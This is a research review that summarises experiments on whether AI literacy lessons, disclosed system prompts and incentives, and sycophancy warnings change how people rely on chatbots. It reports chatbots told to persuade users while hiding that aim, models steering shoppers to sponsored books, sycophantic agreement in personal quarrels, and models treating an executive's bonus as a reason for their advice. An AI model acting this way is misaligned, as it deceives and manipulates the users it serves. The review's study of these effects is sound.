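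The amounts of money look more favourable. Counting those who paid nothing, the charity received about $50 per player and $47 per video watcher, while the manipulative chatbot received about $11 and $20 respectively. We would expect this pattern from selective doubt, but only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot anything, so a few unusual participants could have produced the difference.

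Even if the effect is real, the RLHF stage may not have contributed to it. Players also saw examples of manipulative dialogue and learned that models can imitate persuasive techniques. A lesson about persuasion that never mentioned training might have worked just as well.

### Doubt without a way to use it

The game experiment could not measure discrimination, because its chatbots did not give answers that were right or wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers, but in a very small sample of 36 Estonian students in their final year of high school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a favorable general introduction to its strengths.

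The longer text describes ChatGPT as a very large statistical model that predicts the next word, trained on almost all the public text on the internet. The text does not mention human feedback. One tip, related to sycophancy, is to ask neutrally for an evaluation of a piece of writing, because asking whether it is good may make ChatGPT more likely to answer "Yes". Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

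All the students then worked through eight mathematical puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen four right answers and four wrong ones. For each puzzle, students either used GPT-4o's answer or picked from four other options.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full lesson (19 students) | 63.2% | 48.7% | about 14 points |
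| Read the introduction only (17 students) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25 points |

Over-reliance was slightly lower among students who had read the lesson (48.7% against 55.9%), but the difference was not significant. Their under-reliance was nearly twice as high (36.8% against 19.1%), a significant difference (p = .025). On these averages, the taught students were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, a poorer result than if they had simply become more doubtful of right and wrong answers alike.

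That conclusion is uncertain because the study had so few students. There were only four puzzles of each kind, so the significant result means that a typical taught student rejected about 1.5 right answers instead of 0.8. The drop in discrimination is even less certain. If students' scores on the two kinds of puzzle were unrelated, the standard error of the 10-point difference between the groups would be about 12 points, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The study was also too small to rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance. It provides some evidence that a lesson can backfire, but weaker evidence that lessons usually do.

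The lesson may have backfired because it gave students a reason to doubt every answer but no way to tell which ones to doubt. They read that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple logic, sounds confident when it is wrong and makes mistakes unpredictably, all of which was accurate for the model they were using. They also read that they should ask the same question several times and check facts elsewhere, which is hard to do with a screenshot of a logic puzzle.

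Careful reading could have exposed some of the errors. In one screenshot, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still used its answer. The lesson did not make students spend longer on their decisions, and spending longer might not have helped much. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of the right answers.

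Students also gained little from rejecting wrong answers. Across both groups, they rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then found the right one 22 times, or 32%, while guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The invented user in the earlier example solved half of such problems alone. People gain less from spotting bad advice, however accurately they spot it, when their own answers are closer to guesses.

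### Knowing when the model fails

Two earlier experiments had better results with texts about as short, and Puppart and Aru describe both as evidence that their own lesson might have worked. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) had people read a brief caution that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data, which significantly reduced over-reliance. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI*, Morrill and Noetel (2023) used a five-minute text that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, as better calibration requires. Since these short texts helped, the shortness of the Estonian lesson cannot fully explain its failure.

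Chiang and Yin's caution names a condition under which the AI is likely to fail, so readers can check whether their case meets it. They cannot do this with the Estonian lesson's warning that "mistakes are unpredictable", and that difference may matter. The reduction in over-reliance alone does not prove that people used the caution this way, since doubting the AI in every case would also reduce it. The earlier experiments also used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a chatbot like ChatGPT differently.

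An explanation of RLHF could name a condition of this kind. A user who learns that training can reward agreement has a reason to be suspicious when the assistant endorses an opinion they have just expressed, or drops an answer because they objected. An account of raters and reward models that didn't identify these situations would leave users in about the same position as the Estonian students, who had a reason for doubt but didn't know which answers to doubt.

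### Reacting to contradictions

People may also become more selective without being told what to look for. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, nearly the same introduction and conclusion, and a similar passage about learning from large amounts of text. The "machine" video also explained next-word prediction, including how a model uses context and then picks from the most probable words. The "tool" video suggested uses and gave prompting tips, and the "companion" video compared talking to a language model to talking to a caring friend.

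In their second study, in August 2025, the team randomly assigned 604 American adults to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then answered eight factual questions, each with two options, with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The team had generated Theta's answers beforehand with GPT-4o. Half were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. In one of the contradictory answers, Theta answered that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving in the area is completely banned.

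The videos did not significantly change how much people relied on Theta overall (p = .487). Without a video, participants agreed with it 75.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video.

But the machine video did change which answers people accepted. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the contradictory ones, a gap of 23 points. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 87.3% and 57.1%, a gap of 30 points. The effect of contradictions differed significantly between the videos (p = .012). Unlike the Estonian lesson, this explanation of next-word prediction made people more sensitive to contradictions without making them reject more answers overall.

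However, being more sensitive to Theta's contradictions could not help anyone in this experiment choose the correct option, because half of the contradictory answers were right and half of the consistent ones were wrong. The experiment therefore did not test whether the machine video helped people catch errors, and Chen and colleagues did not analyse whether the videos changed how people responded to right and wrong answers. They had deliberately chosen questions that few participants could answer. Participants agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong (79.7%) than when it was right (70.7%), perhaps because they started with mistaken beliefs, but this difference just missed significance.

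In ordinary use, an answer that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong, so the same vigilance could improve people's decisions. It would help less against sycophancy, because an assistant can endorse a user's mistake in a consistent answer, and the machine video did not prepare viewers for this.

### Practice at questioning the answer

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues combined explanation with practice. French pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may still be wrong. They discussed faulty answers as a class, then worked in small groups, each with a goal and a draft prompt. The groups predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot and judged the answer. If necessary, they revised the prompt or continued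 the conversation.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed to give a good answer.

| Behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
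| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

There is only weak evidence that the workshop made pupils more selective about prompts. The workshop group accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts and almost as many complete ones, but a direct test of whether the workshop had a different effect on the two kinds of prompt was not significant (p = .228). The difference in d′, a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart, was not significant either (p = .150), so workshop pupils may have been only slightly better at spotting a bad prompt. There is much clearer evidence that they were far more likely to ask follow-up questions when an answer was disappointing.

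Practice also seems to have made the workshop pupils' doubt less harmful to their answers. When pupils without the workshop replaced a complete prompt with one of their own, their answers scored about 4.3 points lower than when they kept it. Workshop pupils who did the same scored about 1.6 points higher. Both groups sometimes rejected good help, but the trained pupils could replace it with something that worked. The Estonian students had no such skill when they rejected ChatGPT's correct answers.

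The researchers also asked pupils whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Workshop pupils' ratings depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as more accurate judgement. To protect privacy, they did not collect the conversations, so they compared the pupils' judgements with the quality that each type of prompt usually produced, not with the answer each pupil received.

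The biggest weakness is that the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so assignment was not random. The analysis also leaves out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Differences between the groups in science ability or motivation could therefore explain the one-point gain in final scores. They are a less convincing explanation for the doubling of follow-up questions, but cannot be ruled out.

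It is also unclear whether the pupils heard anything about sycophancy. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, a summary of the study for teachers, lists it among the workshop's topics, alongside hallucinations and bias. But Clerc and colleagues write that detecting sycophantic behaviour was outside the scope of both the workshop and their measurements. Even if the workshop mentioned it, the results show only how pupils handled vague prompts and incomplete answers. A pupil who has learned to ask for missing information may still believe a chatbot that praises a bad argument.

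### Why use alone may not be enough

The workshop pupils predicted what a chatbot would do and then found out what it did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that finding out is important. Participants had a series of conversations with assistants that differed in how helpful they were. When participants received feedback after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful and unhelpful assistants to different degrees. Without feedback, their reliance did not change systematically, and all the assistants were still highly persuasive at the end of the series.

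This makes ordinary users less likely to learn about sycophancy just by using an assistant. Someone who asks for a fact may later discover that the answer was wrong, but someone who is told they were right to walk out on a friend may never get comparable feedback. If the friendship ends, they may take that as proof that the assistant was right. An explanation could be most valuable in these situations, because experience so rarely corrects users, but none of the lessons covered them.

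### Opinions were a poor guide to behaviour

Questionnaires alone would have led the researchers to different conclusions about almost all of these lessons. In the game experiment, average trust fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among people who watched the history video. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure, yet players gave in less often. Neither trust nor self-reported knowledge of AI accounted for the effect. Players who used the hotel chatbot rated it as more truthful and more persuasive than the video watchers did, but booked fewer of the hotels it promoted.

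The workshop barely changed pupils' reported opinions of AI. Neither those opinions nor a questionnaire on how pupils monitored their own thinking reliably predicted what they did with the chatbot. The Estonian students who had read the lesson felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not about its limitations, which the lesson covered at length. They also rejected more of ChatGPT's right answers.

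Explaining how a language model works doesn't necessarily put people off. In Chen and colleagues' first study, with 470 participants in November 2024, people who had watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who had watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale). They were also more confident that they could get the models to do what they wanted. This may somewhat reassure companies that worry about scaring customers with technical explanations, although the video didn't cover flattery or incentives.

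### What each lesson can and cannot credit

| Lesson | Length | Account of the model | Practice | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru's text | About 4 minutes | Next-word prediction and common failures | None | A short general introduction |
| Chen and colleagues' machine video | Under 5 minutes | Next-word prediction | None | Two other videos, or none |
| Fan and colleagues' game | About 15 minutes | Pre-training, fine-tuning and RLHF | Playing the model in training | A video on the history of AI |
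| Clerc and colleagues' workshop | 2 hours | How models generate text and fail | Writing prompts and judging answers | No workshop |

Chen and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that explaining the mechanism can change behaviour by itself. The machine group reacted more strongly to contradictions, and merely watching a video about AI is unlikely to explain this, since the other two videos were similar in length and style. But the machine video differed from the others in vocabulary and tone as well as content, so viewers might have become more careful because they pictured a machine, not because they understood next-word prediction.

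The Estonian text explained how language models work, but it also gave examples of failures and advice on prompts, so any of these could have led students to reject more right answers. The examples are a plausible cause because they showed ChatGPT failing at the kind of reasoning the puzzles required. A text that explained only next-word prediction might have had no effect.

The workshop combined explanation with practice, and the other pupils received nothing in its place. Those who attended improved most clearly at asking follow-up questions, which they had practised, so practice is the likelier cause. But they might have practised less willingly without first learning why models fail. Spending two hours with adults who wanted them to question a chatbot may also have had an effect. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare explanation alone, practice alone and both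 together, with equal time for each.

It is just as hard to tell whether longer lessons work better, because the longest lesson also had the most relevant practice, and Morrill and Noetel had good results with five minutes of reading. It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. The pupils took their test two days after the workshop, while participants in the game, text and video experiments began using a chatbot's answers in the same session as the lesson. A user who reads an explanation when signing up for an assistant would have to remember it for months.

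Only the game taught people that human feedback can reward persuasion, and the effect of that lesson cannot be separated from the effect of the rest of the tutorial. The narrator of Chen and colleagues' companion video instead presents "countless real conversations and human feedback" as the reason a language model can show empathy and compassion. People who watched that video attributed more mental capacities to language models than the other participants did. Most of the script encouraged that view, so the mention of feedback may have contributed little. Still, a company could easily use a true statement about training to reassure users. "People taught it which answers are better" sounds like a recommendation unless users also learn that people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

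## Does revealing an assistant's instructions, values or incentives change how people use it?

An aim disclosure tells users what an assistant tends to promote, which a lesson on training leaves them to work out. It may show the assistant's instructions, describe its values or name who pays for its recommendations. Such disclosures can change behaviour a good deal. When researchers revealed that a chatbot had instructions to persuade, it changed people's opinions about half as much as it did without the disclosure. But students who read an AI tutor's full instructions were no better at handling its bad advice than other students, and most shoppers who saw a "Sponsored" label still chose a sponsored book.

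### A tutor's instructions

Companies that build a product on a language model usually give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions, hidden from users, that defines the assistant's role and limits. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether students would use an AI tutor better if they could read its system prompt. The 199 students were taking an upper-year database course at a Canadian university, and the assignment counted as a bonus towards their grade.

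The first question had five options, and students could select more than one. They answered it alone, then revised their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. Just before the chat, one group read the full system prompt, another read a short summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, and a control group read an unrelated text about education. Everyone had to stay on the page with their text for at least 20 seconds. For half of the students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them for accuracy.

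The tutor was bad at this question. Consulting it lowered students' scores by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Neither disclosure affected the scores or how many selections students changed. But students who had read the full prompt gained less confidence than the control group, which brought their confidence slightly closer to their actual performance. They were also more likely to ask the tutor the question in their own words instead of pasting it in.

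Both disclosures raised expectations that the tutor then failed to meet. Students who read the prompt or the summary raised their ratings of how helpful the tutor would be by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 in the control group. After the chat, ratings fell by 1.28 points among students who had read either disclosure and by 0.83 in the control group. A system prompt describes the tutor the developer wanted, and students could not tell from it how well the actual tutor would perform. When Bo and colleagues asked students what else they would have liked to know, many wanted figures on the tutor's accuracy or details of its training.

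Bo and colleagues suspect that some of the tutor's errors came from sycophancy, because students often asked whether a particular option was correct, and the tutor's tendency to agree made it especially unhelpful on a question where "None of these" was a possible answer. If the researchers are right, even the full prompt could not have warned anyone, because it contained the developer's instructions and sycophancy usually comes from training. So users could read every instruction a company gives an assistant and still not learn that it is sycophantic.

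The reminders inside the replies look more promising, though the evidence is weak. Students who received them lost an average of 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = .06), and changed 1.04 selections, compared with 1.26 (p = .19). Neither difference is statistically significant. Because the tutor's advice lowered scores on average, ignoring it at random would also have helped, so the result cannot show that the reminders made students more selective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence from a simulated medical task. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers stressed how often the AI erred instead of how often it was right.

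### Instructions to persuade

The tutor's instructions were unsurprising, since most students would expect a tutor to give hints and withhold solutions. Disclosure has had much larger effects when the instructions worked against the user. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to win their support and hide that aim. Some participants saw no label, some saw only an AI label, and others saw the AI label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

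Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the quoted instructions. The estimated rise was smaller with the quoted instructions for all 60 policies. People who had read them reported silently arguing back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder, but they did not cut the conversation short. Their resistance fits the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research which predicts that people resist an attempt to influence them once they recognise it. But the card revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Much of the suspicion may have come from learning about the order to conceal, which an ordinary assistant does not have.

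A general warning can work about as well as a more specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that people can "prompt" language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, another group also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The warnings had little effect on general trust in generative AI, which fell by a statistically insignificant 0.83 points out of 100.

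Neither experiment can show that people became better at judging advice. Every chatbot in them was set up to persuade, so nobody used an honest assistant after reading the same message. The topics were also matters of opinion with reasonable arguments on both sides. The British chatbot had instructions to lead with evidence, and people whose opinions shifted half as much may have discounted good evidence along with bad. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can limit manipulation without losing the benefit of accurate AI.

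### A slant in the training data

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing what happens when the assistant is right, and its results are discouraging. The experiment recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

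Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph about how developers train models like ChatGPT. They were warned that the training data often included a lot of material from the other side of politics, which might bias the answers against their own side. Republicans read that the data included mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it included cable news, X and conservative websites. Participants given a stronger version also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

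Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the paragraph on training data and by 0.86 after the stronger version, so the messages reduced the correction by 23% and 28%. The share of people who gave up their belief completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1% with the stronger version. If the economists are right, the disclosure caused under-reliance.

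This paragraph is the closest any of these experiments came to explaining training, although it covered the data and not human feedback. DiGiuseppe and Robison took care to include only factual claims, yet they could describe the same model as left-leaning to one group and right-leaning to the other. A selective account of training can therefore turn people against good advice without saying anything false. Mentioning human raters might have a similar effect on users who imagine that the raters are on the other political side.

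Participants who saw the stronger version wrote more and argued more, rather than simply ceasing to listen. They engaged more with the assistant's claims, which sounds like what a disclosure should achieve, but they did so to defend a mistake.

Another group read a more even-handed notice, which explained that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools instead of final authorities. It made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did reduce influence, possibly because it raised the prospect of deliberate manipulation. People may react more strongly to the idea that an assistant is working against them than to the idea that it is imperfect. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different topics and chatbots with different aims. If it is correct, most companies' notices may have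 little effect, because they amount to telling users that the assistant is imperfect.

### A chart of the assistant's values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, described an assistant's values more broadly. They asked 73 Indians and 76 Americans to write two short pieces, for instance about a favourite food and a favourite celebrity. As people typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey text, which they could accept with Tab. The researchers worried that people who accept many suggestions end up with generic, Western-sounding prose.

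The team asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, at least ten times each and used its average or most common answer. In these answers, family and work were very important "in its life", politics was not at all important, and God rated 7 out of 10. Participants saw the results as bar charts, and one group also saw their own answers next to GPT-4o's.

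| What participants did before writing | Share of the text written by AI |
|---|---|
| Answered the values survey | 36.4% |
| Saw the AI's values | 23.8% |
| Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values | 29.7% |
| Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values next to their own | 32.2% |

Gao and colleagues report that the AI-written share fell by about 20% on average across the three groups that saw the charts. Only one group's drop, to 23.8%, was significant on its own, and a test comparing all four groups found no significant difference (p = .127). The tests also appear to have treated each person's two essays as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

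The significant drop may also not be due to the charts alone, because the group that saw them, unlike the comparison group, had not yet answered a survey about their own values. A cleaner comparison is between people who only answered the survey and people who answered it and then saw the AI's values. Their AI-written shares were 36.4% and 29.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Responses with personal stories or specific reasons were about equally common in the two groups (38.8% and 39.6%), and the essays of those who had seen the charts were, if anything, more alike.

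Even if the charts reduced reliance, they probably did not do so by helping people notice biased suggestions, because the suggestions showed little bias on the displayed values. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare all 21,557 suggestions with each of the 15 displayed values. For most values, more than 85% of the suggestions were neutral. The main exceptions were leisure and family, which about a third of the suggestions supported, as expected in essays about food and holidays. Hardly any suggestions contradicted a displayed value. Participants whose values differed more from the AI's let it write less of their text, but they might have used it less anyway.

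The experiment did not record whether people rejected the suggestions that misrepresented them and kept the ones that matched what they meant, so writing more of their own words is not evidence of better calibration. Someone who types out a sentence that the assistant had already completed correctly has relied on it less, with no gain in calibration. The extra writing may still be worthwhile for its own sake, particularly in an essay about a childhood meal.

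Warnings also do not necessarily protect writers when an assistant's suggestions really are slanted. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about public issues with an assistant that steered them towards one side. Their attitudes moved in that direction, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not help. Participants tended not to notice that the suggestions were biased. Suggested wording is much easier to accept without thinking than a chatbot's explicit argument for a policy, which a warned person can dispute.

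### When human advisers declare an interest

Researchers studied the effects of human advisers revealing that they stand to gain from their advice before chatbots carried advertising. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Some of the people advised by the second group learned about this incentive.

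| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

People became more sceptical when they knew about the incentive, and the gap between the suggestion they heard and the estimate they gave grew from about $3 to about $6. But the advisers also knew about the disclosure, and they raised their suggestions by about $4, which more than cancelled out the extra scepticism. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the people they advised worse off.

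People discounted the advice too little, probably because they had no way of knowing how biased it was and because a number is hard to ignore once heard. The advisers also exaggerated more. They may have been making up for the discount they expected, or felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found another reason people may not act on a disclosure. Participants trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest, but they felt more pressure to follow the advice because rejecting it would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when they could decide in private.

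Disclosure does not always make advisers worse. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers avoid the conflict of interest, and more of them did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the recipients of advice could punish advisers at their own expense. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found, as their title puts it, that *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Whether advisers exaggerate after a disclosure seems to depend partly on the consequences they could face for exaggerating.

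### "Sponsored" books

Companies that run chatbots now have commercial interests to disclose. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google brought advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes earlier tests of 23 leading models, in which most of the models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator.

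*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on disclosing such interests. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books it had favoured.

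| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

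The labels and the warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. About 20% would have chosen one by chance, so on this estimate the disclosure removed roughly a seventh of the chatbot's influence. The true effect could be larger, since the margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points. The researchers tested the labelled and unlabelled versions in separate studies about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment.

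Even so, the disclosure had much less effect here than in the experiments on politics, possibly because of the chatbot's tactics. It praised sponsored books, but the best predictor of people choosing one was how it described the others, either with caveats or in a few flat words. A label on the sponsored book does not draw attention to faint praise for the others. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. A sycophantic reply about a quarrel can similarly mislead by leaving out the other person's side.

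Participants' choices after the experiment support the researchers' suspicion. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they chose again after the researchers explained the whole set-up. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the labelled group, almost exactly as much as in the other groups whose chatbots had tried to persuade them. If the labels had already made the steering clear, the explanation should have surprised the labelled group less.

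People may also have had fewer existing opinions to set against the chatbot's suggestions. Most adults have some opinion on taxes or immigration before a chatbot brings up the subject, but few have one on a novel they have never heard of. Following the chatbot may not have left people much worse off either, since they were about as likely to keep their book whichever version of the shop they used. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the chatbot redirected people's choices than that they chose badly.

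Commercial disclosures may work better when they concern profit directly. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites an experiment by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to products recommended by a person. That would be a change in behaviour, but not better calibration if the recommendations were good.

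A disclosure could also tell users how to respond. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table was enough to overcome sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A notice could therefore read, "Some of these products are sponsored, so ask for a table comparing them with the alternatives." This would point users to the information that the bookshop chatbot played down. Nobody appears to have tested such a notice on people.

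### Could a model exaggerate after a disclosure?

People probably discount an AI's advice too little, as those who guessed at the coins did. The bookshop experiment provides fairly direct evidence of this, because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so an informed shopper had no reason to favour them. The right discount is harder to determine in the politics experiments, because shifting one's views half as far might be a sensible response to arguments that are true but one-sided.

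Social pressure is probably a smaller problem with a chatbot. A notice on a screen usually comes from the company, and the user decides alone. Sah and her colleagues found that the pressure eased under similar conditions. Some people may still feel awkward about rejecting a friendly assistant's advice.

Human advisers exaggerate after a disclosure partly because they know it was made. A model can respond to a disclosure only if information about it reaches the model's input, and a banner in an app may not be part of that input. In the British experiment on political persuasion, the researchers ruled out any such response by never sending the chatbot's server information about which disclosure a participant had seen. In the bookshop experiment, the models promoted sponsored books in nearly the same way with and without labels. They wrote 64 more words about sponsored books than about others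 when there were labels, and 67 more when there weren't. The only notable change with labels was that the models sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

An assistant's own openness about a conflict of interest is a weak safeguard. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested models on business decisions that could affect an executive's bonus. In one trial, the company's projected income was $30,000 short of the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, more than enough to reach the target. The paper found that models may mention such a bonus openly but present it as a business reason for their recommendation, rather than as a conflict to set aside. A reader might take this openness for honesty and trust the advice more.

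Training could also bring exaggeration back. Suppose a company adds a notice about sponsored products and users start to discount the assistant's recommendations. If the company keeps training the assistant on sales or user ratings, the training will favour whatever wording still persuades people who have read the notice. The assistant's recommendations would become more insistent, much as the human advisers' did, without anyone intending it. This is speculation, and testing it would mean following a product through several rounds of training, whereas all the experiments here ended within a single session.

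The incentive most closely related to sycophancy is a company's interest in having users enjoy talking to its assistant and keep coming back. No published experiment appears to have told users about this incentive and measured what they did next. The results on persuasion may not apply to sycophancy, because most people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments talked to a chatbot that argued against their view, so they probably had objections ready. In the British experiment, people who already supported the policy argued back less than those who opposed it, although the disclosure seemed to increase arguing by about the same amount in both groups. A sycophantic assistant argues for what the user already believes, so a user who wants to act on a disclosure has to find objections to their own opinion.

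## Do warnings about sycophancy reduce its influence?

A sycophancy warning at least tells users that they may need to look for those objections. Three research teams tested such warnings in 2026, and none found that a warning clearly reduced a sycophantic chatbot's influence, although two found that warned people thought slightly less of the chatbot. Together, the results suggest that warnings do little to reduce this influence. But the experiment on personal conflicts is less conclusive than its title implies. Also, a study in which the chatbot always flatters cannot show whether warned people would still accept its agreement when it was deserved.

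### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warning labels using the live-chat design of Cheng and colleagues, in which people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot for eight turns. They recruited 2,800 people online and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each person read descriptions of ambiguous disputes, one at a time, until they recognised one as "very similar" to something they had experienced. The disputes involved leaving someone out, making someone uncomfortable, getting involved in someone else's business, or boundaries in a relationship.

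Everyone talked to the same chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and not to suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it. Only the banner above the chat differed, and it stayed on screen throughout.

| Group | Banner |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| AI disclosure | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| Sycophancy warning | A statement that the chatbot is AI, then "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." |
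| Warning with harms | The sycophancy warning, then a sentence about "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being" |

After the chat, participants rated the chatbot, how much they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, as in the earlier live chat. The next table gives each effect as d, the difference in standard deviations from the group without a label. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small.

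| Outcome | AI disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (is it honest and well-meaning?) | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust (is it competent and reliable?) | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of the replies | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
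| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The AI disclosure had no significant effect on any measured outcome. The two sycophancy warnings made people think somewhat less of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people perceive a sycophantic chatbot and how much it influences them, so warnings may offer "a false sense of protection".

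All of these effects are small, including the statistically significant ones. If we picked one person at random from those who saw the shorter warning and one from those who saw no label, the warned person would report less moral trust about 55% of the time (d = 0.18), compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The figure is about 53% for objectivity and performance trust (d = 0.11). It is between 52% and 53% for feeling in the right, where the paper treats the effects as an absence of influence.

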